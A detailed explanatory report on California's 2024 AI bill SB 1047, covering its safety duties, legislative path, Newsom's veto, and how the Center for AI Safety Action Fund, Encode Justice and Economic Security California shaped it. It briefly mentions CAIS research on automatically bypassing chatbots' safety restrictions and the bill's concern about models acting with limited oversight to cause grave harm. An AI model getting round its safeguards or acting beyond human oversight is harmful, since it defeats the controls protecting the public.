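# The Center for AI Safety and California's SB 1047: How an Advocacy Group Helped Write an AI Bill

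## What was SB 1047, and what does a bill's sponsor do?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest and most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size rather than by how people use them.

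Three outside organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research charity founded in 2022. Young activists founded Encode Justice, an AI policy group later renamed Encode. Economic Security California Action campaigns in the state for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power.

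### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor put its main duties on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, a model would have been covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, the cost threshold would have been harder to reach: at half the price, a developer could have run 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the $100 million, which would only have risen with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a model that cost less than that to train, however dangerous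 the model was.

A company could also have become a developer by fine-tuning, which means training someone else's finished model further on new data, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for "derivatives" of its model, such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Oddly, the list of derivatives includes lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading most cheap fine-tunes fall into neither category.

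The duties all turned on the risk of "critical harm". The bill gave that name to four kinds of harm, if a covered model or a derivative caused them or "materially enabled" them:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
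- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from larger software to which the model had not materially contributed. The definition also did not cover discrimination, fraud on an ordinary scale or lost jobs.

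Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by the most capable attackers. It also had to be able to shut the model down fully, a capability critics called a "kill switch". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every derivative under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded, which mattered to companies that publish their models for anyone to run. When deciding on a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

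The bill centred on the safety and security protocol, a written plan that each developer would have drawn up for itself. The plan had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests allowed for later modifications, and the conditions for a full shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the plan every year and publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets, public safety and legally confidential material. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could ask for the unredacted version.

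The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, but did not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. It listed four factors that bear on whether a developer had met the standard: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None was conclusive, but because a court would have considered the comparison with other companies, a developer well behind its peers would have been in a weak position.

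Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not go ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. Within 30 days of release, and every year afterwards, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of its controls. From 1 January 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance and publish a redacted version of the report.

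The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law. The same protection applied if an employee had reason to think any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Developers also had to give staff a way to complain anonymously within the company.

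The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing for damages and court orders. Apart from the penalties for mistreating whistleblowers, developers could have been fined only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that filed its paperwork late could have faced a court order, but not one of these fines. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million.

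The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

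The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation in the public interest, which placed no burden on developers. The bill would have set up a consortium to design a framework for the cluster and report by 1 January 2026, but only if the legislature later funded that work. It would not have created the cluster itself, though people often describe it that way. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations under the act, including changes to the computing thresholds.

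### How the bill moved through the legislature

California's legislature has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill starts in the house of the legislator who introduces it. Policy committees examine its subject matter, an appropriations committee examines its cost, and then the full house votes. The other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does.

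| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener puts forward SB 294, an "intent bill" that states an aim without operative rules |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hearing |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves an amended bill, 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee hearing |
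| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee hearing |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with major amendments |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amends the text, first with the committee's changes and then again |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

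No committee stopped the bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* lists six favourable committee reports between April and August, three in each house. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records a committee vote on 16 May in which all five Democrats voted in favour and the two Republicans voted neither for nor against.

This report uses 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate as the final votes on SB 1047, though some published accounts give 49–15 and 29–9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, lists by name 48 members who voted for the bill and 16 who voted against it. The journal notes members who switched their votes on several other bills that day, but has no such note for SB 1047. For the Senate, LegiPlex's copy of the bill's official history gives 30–9 and cites a page in the Senate's journal.

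The bill also split the Democratic majority. Seven Democrats joined nine Republicans in voting no, and two Republicans voted yes. That morning 77 members had answered the roll, but only 64 voted on SB 1047. An ordinary bill needs 41 yes votes in the Assembly no matter how many members vote, so not voting has much the same effect as voting no but attracts less publicity.

### Author, sponsor, supporter and Legislative Counsel

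In the US Congress, the "sponsor" of a bill is the member who introduces it. California uses the word differently, and this has caused a good deal of confusion about SB 1047. The legislator who introduces a California bill is its author. The author decides what to propose, presents the bill to committees, negotiates with opponents and chooses which changes to accept. That control has limits, since a committee can make its approval conditional on amendments and either house can amend a bill on the floor. But the author can always drop a bill that has become something else, and the political responsibility is the author's. For SB 1047 the author was Wiener. (A senator cannot present a bill on the Assembly floor, so Assembly Member Bennett did that for him on 28 August.)

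A sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill. It may bring the idea to a legislator, or a legislator who already has an idea may seek a sponsor. The sponsor typically helps draft the text, finds expert witnesses, recruits allies, answers technical questions from legislative staff and lobbies for votes. Trade associations, unions, charities, cities and state agencies all sponsor bills, usually with little notice outside Sacramento. A sponsor cannot vote on the bill or amend it. Its influence depends on the legislator's trust and on knowing more about the subject than the legislator's office has time to learn.

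A company, union or private citizen can support a bill by writing to a committee in favour of it, without having worked on it. Before each hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that explains the bill and usually lists its sponsors, supporters and opponents. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing, covers the 20 March version of the bill, which still provided for a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. The text kept changing, so an endorsement or criticism from the spring may not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

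The Office of Legislative Counsel, which is the legislature's legal staff, helps draft nearly every bill. Its attorneys turn a proposal into statutory language, fit it into the existing codes and write the neutral digest at the front of each version. They work for whichever legislator asks and take no position on policy. The sponsor, the Legislative Counsel and the author can therefore all truthfully be said to have written a bill, since the sponsor may have supplied the substance, the Legislative Counsel put it into legal form, and the author decided to put it before the Senate.

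### What charities may do

Federal tax law affects which groups sponsor bills. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, including most research institutes. They pay no income tax on donations, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, they may not campaign for or against candidates, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do.

Charities can still lobby, though many people take this to mean that they cannot. A charity can also choose a fixed spending limit in place of the vague "substantial part" test. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its purposes each year, plus smaller percentages of any spending above that, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. Urging a legislator to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying, but nonpartisan research does not, nor does technical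 advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing.

Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organisations. They too pay no income tax on donations, but their donors get no deduction. They may lobby without limit for their purposes and take some part in elections, as long as that is not their main activity. An advocacy group with a research arm therefore often sets up both a charity that publishes and a 501(c)(4) that lobbies. The two can share a name, staff and leaders if they keep separate accounts. If the charity pays for the other body's lobbying, the money counts against the charity's own lobbying limit.

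CAIS and its Action Fund are a pair of this kind. The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, though accounts of the bill often name "the Center for AI Safety" as a sponsor instead.

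## Who started the bill and who wrote its text?

Scott Wiener was working on AI safety before he had any sponsors. In an August 2024 interview with the legal website Lawfare, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said he had started about a year and a half earlier. That puts the start in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

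### From the salons to SB 294

Many AI researchers and founders are Wiener's constituents. He gave his fullest account of the bill's origin in a podcast episode, *Scaling Laws* by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025). People he trusted at AI companies and start-ups asked him to talk about safety, and he went to a series of dinners and salons. The people he met there were excited about the technology but worried that the only safeguards were non-binding promises from the companies, and they wanted to explore legislation. In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished in 2024, Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang described the guests at the same salons as young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers.

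Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken it to heart. Alexander did not claim that this conversation alone started the bill, and he took the rest of his account from anonymous supporters. None of these accounts identifies who ran the salons, so it is unclear whether anyone from CAIS attended.

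Dean Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics and then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, traced the connection further back. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he argued that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about human extinction. Its main grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing. Of that, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021. The grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had allies in common, but Ball offered no evidence that anyone in the housing movement had talked to Wiener about AI.

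In September 2023 Wiener published his outline, SB 294. It was too late in the year for the bill to go through committees, and he wanted comments before writing a full version. His office described the plan in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023). Companies developing the most advanced models would have to test them for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found. They would be liable for harm if they failed to take proper precautions. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of their largest customers, and the state would set up CalCompute. The amount of computing used in training would determine which models the rules covered.

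So several main parts of SB 1047 were in place before the sponsors, by their own account, joined the project. But the announcement included no computing threshold, no figure for how much damage counted as a catastrophe, and no scale of fines.

In a press release, Wiener's office credited one outside group with helping to develop SB 294: the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation founded by Paul Christiano. The office also quoted Katja Grace of AI Impacts, another research group, and the investor Roy Bahat, but did not mention CAIS. The release may not list everyone Wiener consulted, but it doesn't support the idea that the outline came from CAIS.

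Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he then texted a link to the outline to investors and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. Before introducing SB 1047, he also sent a draft to several people who later opposed it. He said some of them had called it reasonable, but he would not name them, so nobody can check that claim.

Part of Ball's account is similar to Wiener's, though Ball had no wish to help Wiener's case. He wrote that legislators first looked to AI safety groups for guidance partly because nobody else turned up. He still blamed Wiener for the result. The US Senate had invited more than 150 people with a range of views to forums starting in autumn 2023, while Wiener, according to Ball, turned to CAIS. Both men's accounts suggest that few of the bill's future opponents were paying attention while it took shape.

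### CAIS before the bill

AI researcher Dan Hendrycks founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang and became its director. Besides doing technical research, the charity tries to bring more people into AI safety. By the time SB 294 appeared, its researchers had published a survey of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, from engineered pandemics to autonomous warfare. They had also worked with Carnegie Mellon University on an automated way to bypass chatbots' safety restrictions. CAIS ran a computing cluster for other safety researchers, an online course and a fellowship for philosophers.

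CAIS was best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy proposals, but it made CAIS an obvious contact for a legislator who had begun asking about AI safety that year.

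Open Philanthropy was a large donor to CAIS. Brandon Gorrell, writing in the online magazine Pirate Wires in July 2024, put its grants at about $10 million, and Ball later gave a similar figure. CAIS had received millions from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024). Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, so this is probably the same money.

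These figures are for the charity. Neither Gorrell nor Ball reported how much of the money, if any, went to its sister organisation, the Action Fund, or how much the Fund spent on lobbying. The charity's grants do not show how much the Fund spent on the bill. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing their total spending and the bills they lobbied on, but the reports do not divide the spending between bills or record who drafted any text.

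### How the Action Fund came about

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, often spoke for it during the campaign. In May 2024 he debated the bill with Ball on *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said CAIS had created the Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept getting in touch. CAIS wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work, which he said a charity could not do, although charities are allowed to do some lobbying. He said Wiener then published his intent bill and asked CAIS and the other two sponsors to help him fill in the details.

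Calvin gave much the same account in August 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said Wiener had become interested through conversations in San Francisco, published the outline and then looked for organisations that could help turn it into detailed legislation.

Neither interview makes clear whether the Fund already existed when Wiener asked for help. Gorrell originally wrote that Wiener contacted CAIS, which then set up the Fund. After hearing from Calvin, Pirate Wires added that Wiener approached the new Fund about co-sponsoring the bill. But according to the magazine's correction note, Calvin had said that the Fund was created after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor," which reverses the order in the corrected article. The note may contain an error, or Wiener may have raised the idea more than once. None of these accounts gives a date for the Fund's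 creation.

If Wiener's request came before the Fund, CAIS may have created the Fund, a lobbying organisation, largely to work on his bill. If the Fund came first, CAIS had already decided to go into politics, and SB 1047 was its first big opportunity. In both versions, Wiener approached CAIS about a bill, rather than CAIS bringing one to him. Both versions depend on what Calvin said.

### Why a state law?

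Semafor called Hendrycks one of the bill's chief backers and reported that fear of a second Trump presidency was driving the bill. In 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies building powerful models to share safety test results with the government. CAIS and similar groups worried that Trump would undo the order.

Hendrycks himself was more guarded. He told Semafor that reducing the risks of AI was a critical issue for both parties. He said that if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety, it would "make things difficult", and it might make sense not to ally with him. That explains why he was worried about Washington, but it is not quite an argument for a state law. His comments to Metz and Kang were even more general. He said that complex systems behave in unexpected ways, and that the bill would make companies look for hazards and put safeguards in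 place. A federal law could also have required companies to do those things.

Wiener argued more directly for a state law, telling Semafor that any president can change an executive order, so it was important to have an actual law. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

Calvin agreed that some things could only be done by statute, and said on The Cognitive Revolution that California was an important place to do them. He wanted to attach legal consequences to the voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone waiting for Congress might wait a very long time, and that California had gone ahead on data privacy and green energy when Congress stalled. He also wanted to pass a law in 2024 because AI was improving quickly and new laws take time to put into effect.

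The sponsors had a practical reason too. Wiener had already published an outline and was asking for help with it.

### Who wrote the text?

SB 1047 was introduced less than five months after the outline. In between, Calvin told 80,000 Hours, the sponsors worked on putting "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's ideas. Wiener's office named the three sponsors in its announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where Calvin called the bill "Senator Wiener's legislation". Sponsors normally credit the legislator when a bill is announced, so that phrase is little evidence of who drafted it.

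In July Gorrell made the much stronger claim in Pirate Wires that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". He relied partly on Calvin's podcast interview and on what Hendrycks had done since February. Shortly after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a detailed explanation and defence of its provisions. He linked to a page, paid for by the Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. On 2 July, the day of the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing, he testified in favour of the bill.

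This evidence shows that Hendrycks knew the bill well and campaigned for it, but sponsors routinely explain and defend their bills, whoever drafted them. Gorrell produced no early draft and no witness to the drafting. His main concern was a possible conflict of interest, since Hendrycks had also co-founded the AI safety company Gray Swan. That argument is stronger if Hendrycks's organisation wrote the bill.

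Ball then repeated the phrase "in all but name" and called Hendrycks the intellectual driving force behind the bill. He referred readers to Pirate Wires for the details, so his article is not independent confirmation. Daniel Jeffries, another critic, told Ars Technica in July 2024 that non-profit groups such as CAIS had originally drafted the bill, but there is no sign that he witnessed the drafting. Ball had at least heard an account from someone involved, because he was on the May podcast with Calvin.

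Calvin said there that the sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. He also mentioned amendments to the language, according to the automatic transcript, which is garbled at this point. Gorrell left those words out of his tidied-up quotation, although they would have helped his case because they are the closest Calvin came to saying that the sponsors had written parts of the text themselves.

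Calvin also told 80,000 Hours that some legislators leave a lot to their staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details". Calvin worked on the bill, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to play down the Fund's role, since opponents could more easily attack a bill that a senator seemed to have handed over to a lobbying group.

Wiener had the same reason, and probably a stronger one. According to Metz and Kang, he said he had created SB 1047 with input from CAIS's lobbying arm. In 2025 he told Frazier and colleagues that "we put 1047 together", without saying who else he meant. When they raised the accusation that he had worked in secret and listened to only one side, he dismissed it as a conspiracy theory and pointed to the outline he had published in 2023. The outline is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but it does not show who wrote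 the detailed provisions that came later.

Hendrycks and Wiener's legislative director could probably say more about how the bill was drafted. Hendrycks's comments to Semafor and the New York Times covered only the risks and the purpose of the bill, and neither Gorrell nor Ball quoted the legislative director.

Alexander, another supporter, went further than Calvin, writing in Astral Codex Ten that the bill owed many of its specifics to the three sponsors. He was on their side and had talked to people involved in the campaign. But he said only that he imagined CAIS had provided technical expertise. He credited the idea of CalCompute to Economic Security California's parent group, although Wiener's outline had already included it.

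The official papers are of limited help in identifying who wrote the bill's text. In its April analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that earlier amendments had mistakenly left a few words in the definition of a covered model, and that "the author" had agreed to remove them. Wiener, as the bill's author, could agree to this no matter who had written the words, and the note does not identify that person. Early drafts and emails might, but they may never become public because California's open-records law for the legislature largely exempts preliminary drafts and legislators' correspondence.

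The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because the sponsors could have drafted most of the technical provisions while Wiener decided which ones to keep. The available evidence suggests that Wiener most likely supplied the framework and the sponsors much of the detail. The Action Fund was probably the most important of the three sponsors on technical matters, given CAIS's expertise, but nobody has shown which passages it wrote. "In all but name" goes too far because it leaves out the outline Wiener had already published and the work of the other sponsors, the Legislative Counsel and Wiener's own office.

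The bill's contents are one more clue. Ball wrote that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. If he was right, the threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher than the one CAIS wanted. Calvin pointed out that many people in AI safety would also have liked licences for developers, government testing, or strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. The bill had none of these. Perhaps Wiener held the sponsors back, but they may equally have chosen to ask for less to give the bill a better chance of passing. In May Calvin was already defending it as a moderate proposal with many concessions.

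## Why did Encode Justice and Economic Security California join?

The Action Fund came to SB 1047 from research into AI catastrophes, but its partner Encode Justice began with a fight over bail, and its other partner, Economic Security California Action, grew out of campaigns about household incomes and corporate power.

### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur started Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15 and in high school in San Jose. On its website, the group says it began as a single-issue campaign against a California ballot measure. According to The Hindu, this was Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms. These algorithms estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime while awaiting trial. Critics called the algorithms racially biased, and voters rejected the measure that November.

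By the following summer the group was turning to schools, as The Star reported in *‘Adults have failed’* (2021). It objected to software that monitors students during exams and to systems meant to predict which students will be violent. These algorithms were all already in use, and the group complained that they were unfair or unreliable.

By 2024 the group claimed 1,000 young members across every inhabited continent. Revanur was a student at Stanford, and newspapers often called her the Greta Thunberg of AI. Her official Encode Justice biography, *Sneha Revanur*, describes her as the youngest person on TIME magazine's first list of 100 influential people in AI.

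Less is known about the group's funding. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile from the conservative Capital Research Center, names the first funder as Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife set up. If the profile is right, Encode's first money came from outside the effective altruist network that Ball linked to Wiener, but that doesn't show who was funding its work by 2024.

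Revanur explained how the group's focus moved from bail to catastrophic risks in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Qureshi (2026) recorded that May. She said that in 2020 she had thought the main danger was that AI would not be good enough, and that people would overestimate it and hand decisions to biased systems to save effort. Friends who worried about much more powerful AI tried to change her mind but failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college, and using such models every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

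Encode Justice had therefore only recently come to worry about catastrophic risk when Wiener introduced SB 1047, 14 months after ChatGPT came out. Revanur was looking back from 2026, when catastrophic risk had become central to her work, and people often simplify the story of how they changed their minds. But the letter her group sent to the Senate in 2024 fits her account.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a long passage from that letter in its April analysis. The passage did not mention bail, schools or bias. Encode wanted developers to test the largest models before release, secure them against hackers, restrict any dangerous abilities and keep monitoring the models afterwards. It linked the bill to national security and to President Biden's executive order. It did not mention extinction, while CAIS quoted its own 2023 statement on the subject in its letter.

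Encode also told the committee that the bill would not burden smaller start-ups and that models of this size would cost at least $100 million. That figure was only an estimate. The version before the committee did not yet have a dollar threshold, and it also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

In the February announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Revanur said that the bill would protect her generation and later ones, and that she was pleased to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill". She didn't say which provisions came from young people. In 2026 she said California's system had let the co-sponsors be in the room while Wiener negotiated the details, though many of the decisions were his. This matches Calvin's account of the drafting.

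### Economic Security California Action

The third sponsor, Economic Security California, is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, the campaigning arm of a national group. Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start that group in 2016 to promote guaranteed income, or regular cash payments without conditions. It helped pay for an experiment in Stockton, California, that gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years. The group later also funded work against monopolies, and that interest led it towards AI.

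Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, presented SB 1047 quite differently from CAIS. Her group's launch announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access and spurring innovation* (2024), opened with CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and gave the details of safety testing several paragraphs later. Olle argued that a handful of companies dominated the AI market, so people with good ideas for science or medicine could not get the computing power to try them. She said a public cluster would give them another way to get it.

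The group made its fullest economic argument in its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI business needs. It added that they also owned businesses that supplied those markets or bought from them, so they could offer better prices to some competitors than to others. AI looked competitive despite this, the group argued, because companies were constantly buying, selling and investing in one another.

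The worry is clearest for a small start-up, which might rent computers from a cloud company that has invested in a rival or sells a competing product. Microsoft was then OpenAI's biggest backer and main supplier of computing, and both Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. A cloud company in that position can give the start-up it backs a secret discount.

The committee also cited figures from the Washington Post. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 of the specialised chips that AI models run on, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three.

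Economic Security California Action had reasons to support the bill even if CAIS was wrong about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Scott Alexander made the same point in Astral Codex Ten, where he called the group a generic progressive non-profit that was not part of what he jokingly called "our conspiracy".

### Whose idea was CalCompute?

Alexander, who credited the group with CalCompute, wrote that someone had "apparently" made some kind of deal to combine its wish list with that of the AI safety groups. He did not say who or when.

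The group's statements do not confirm the story. It praised CalCompute in February, May and August 2024 without claiming to have invented it, and in February Olle credited Wiener with "spearheading" the whole effort. The dates also make Alexander's version less likely, since CalCompute was already in the outline Wiener published, and Calvin says Wiener asked the sponsors for help after that. Olle's group could have suggested the idea to Wiener earlier, but nobody involved has said so publicly. It seems more likely that Wiener had already combined the two halves of the bill himself, and that the group joined because one of them suited its aims.

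The plan shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. In the March version, the state's Department of Technology would have created the cluster with help from outside consultants and could have accepted private donations to pay for it. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that supported the bill, warned that the donors would probably be the large companies the bill regulated, and that they might gain influence over the regulators. It asked Wiener to limit donors' involvement and use public money where possible.

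In June the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that Wiener had agreed to move CalCompute into California's university system. Two months later, Calvin announced the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, saying that a University of California cluster would support open-source and academic researchers who lacked computing power.

The bill's final text is more modest than that. The 14-member consortium planning the cluster would only have had to make "reasonable efforts" to place it within the university. Its members would have included academics, representatives of affected workers, consumer advocates and technical experts. They would have had to estimate CalCompute's cost and identify possible funding, so the legislature was being asked to support the project without knowing what it would cost. The university could still have taken private donations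 for it, without the limits that the Future of Life Institute had wanted.

Even this planning work depended on a later budget. Yet on the day of the Assembly vote, in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Olle described CalCompute as "a new public cloud computing infrastructure", as if the bill would build it. (Newsom signed a new version of the plan in 2025 as part of SB 53, which both groups sponsored.)

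### The pricing rule

The other provision tied to the group would have affected companies more immediately. It would have required developers selling access to covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule, so that customers buying the same quality and quantity paid the same price. The bill would also have banned "unlawful discrimination" and "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access. The discrimination it described was already illegal, so the published schedule was the main new requirement.

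Cluster operators could still have given free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. They could probably have offered bulk discounts too, since the schedule could set different prices for different quantities. They could not have given one favoured start-up a secret discount. But the rule governed sales to customers, and nothing in the committee's description suggests that it would have stopped a company such as Google from training its own models on its own computers at cost, which is arguably a cloud company's biggest advantage.

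The pricing rule also reached further than the bill's safety duties. The identity checks covered only customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. The committee described no such limit on the pricing rule, so it could have applied to ordinary business customers with no connection to dangerous AI.

It is not certain who wrote the rule. The committee quoted both Wiener and Economic Security California Action defending it, and the group's explanation was longer and more detailed. This makes the group the most likely source, though it may have been defending a provision that someone else drafted.

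The rule was still in the bill when the Assembly committee examined it in June, and Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, listed it among the bill's requirements in July. Wiener removed it in the August amendments. Calvin attributed the removal to feedback from "startups and larger companies" about unintended consequences, but did not say what the consequences were.

Surprisingly, start-ups objected to the rule, which was supposed to help them. One possible reason is that cloud companies often give new businesses free credits or special terms, which a uniform price might have ended. Large companies would have had a more obvious reason to object, since they negotiate big contracts one at a time.

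The final text contains no pricing rule. Its numbering jumps from section 22604, on computing clusters, to section 22606, on enforcement, probably because the rule used to be between them. The only parts of the group's case that remained were CalCompute and a nonbinding sentence in the bill's opening findings, which said the state should help make computing power accessible to academic researchers and start-ups as well as large companies.

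### What the partners brought and what they gave up

CAIS brought technical knowledge and contacts among well-known researchers. The other two sponsors gave legislators reasons to vote for the bill that did not depend on believing AI could cause a catastrophe. A legislator who found talk of extinction far-fetched might still like a bill that young people had asked for, or one that promised computing power to universities.

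Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* shows the difference in its statements from all three groups. Calvin spoke about safety testing. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, spoke about responsible development and "proactive governance". Olle said it was long past time to hold Big Tech accountable for its power.

The partners' ties to unions and progressive groups were slow to produce endorsements. The Senate committee's April list has 38 supporters besides the sponsors, mostly AI safety groups, technology start-ups and investors. The committee said the bill had the support of "labor organizations", but the list includes only one union body, the state's district council of Iron Workers. It also includes one branch of Indivisible, a progressive campaign network.

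Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode had put a lot of work into recruiting unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating letters of support. She also said that it had been hard to turn a network of unpaid students into political results, and that she could not honestly claim to speak for the public on AI. Encode was probably useful in Sacramento more for the allies it could bring in than for the 1,000 members on its website.

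CalCompute won some goodwill in the technology industry. Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, welcomed the help for academics and start-ups when Wiener introduced the bill. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as "speculative fiction", commended CalCompute in its letter of opposition. But the praise did very little for the sponsors, because the group still opposed the bill. It also used the competition argument against them, warning that the safety rules would entrench the largest developers and leave fewer new models on the market.

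The alliance made the bill less focused. The committee divided the March version into six main elements, and two of them, CalCompute and the pricing rule, had little to do with preventing critical harm. The sponsors had to defend a rule about cloud prices in a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, and the rule gave start-ups and large companies something else to object to.

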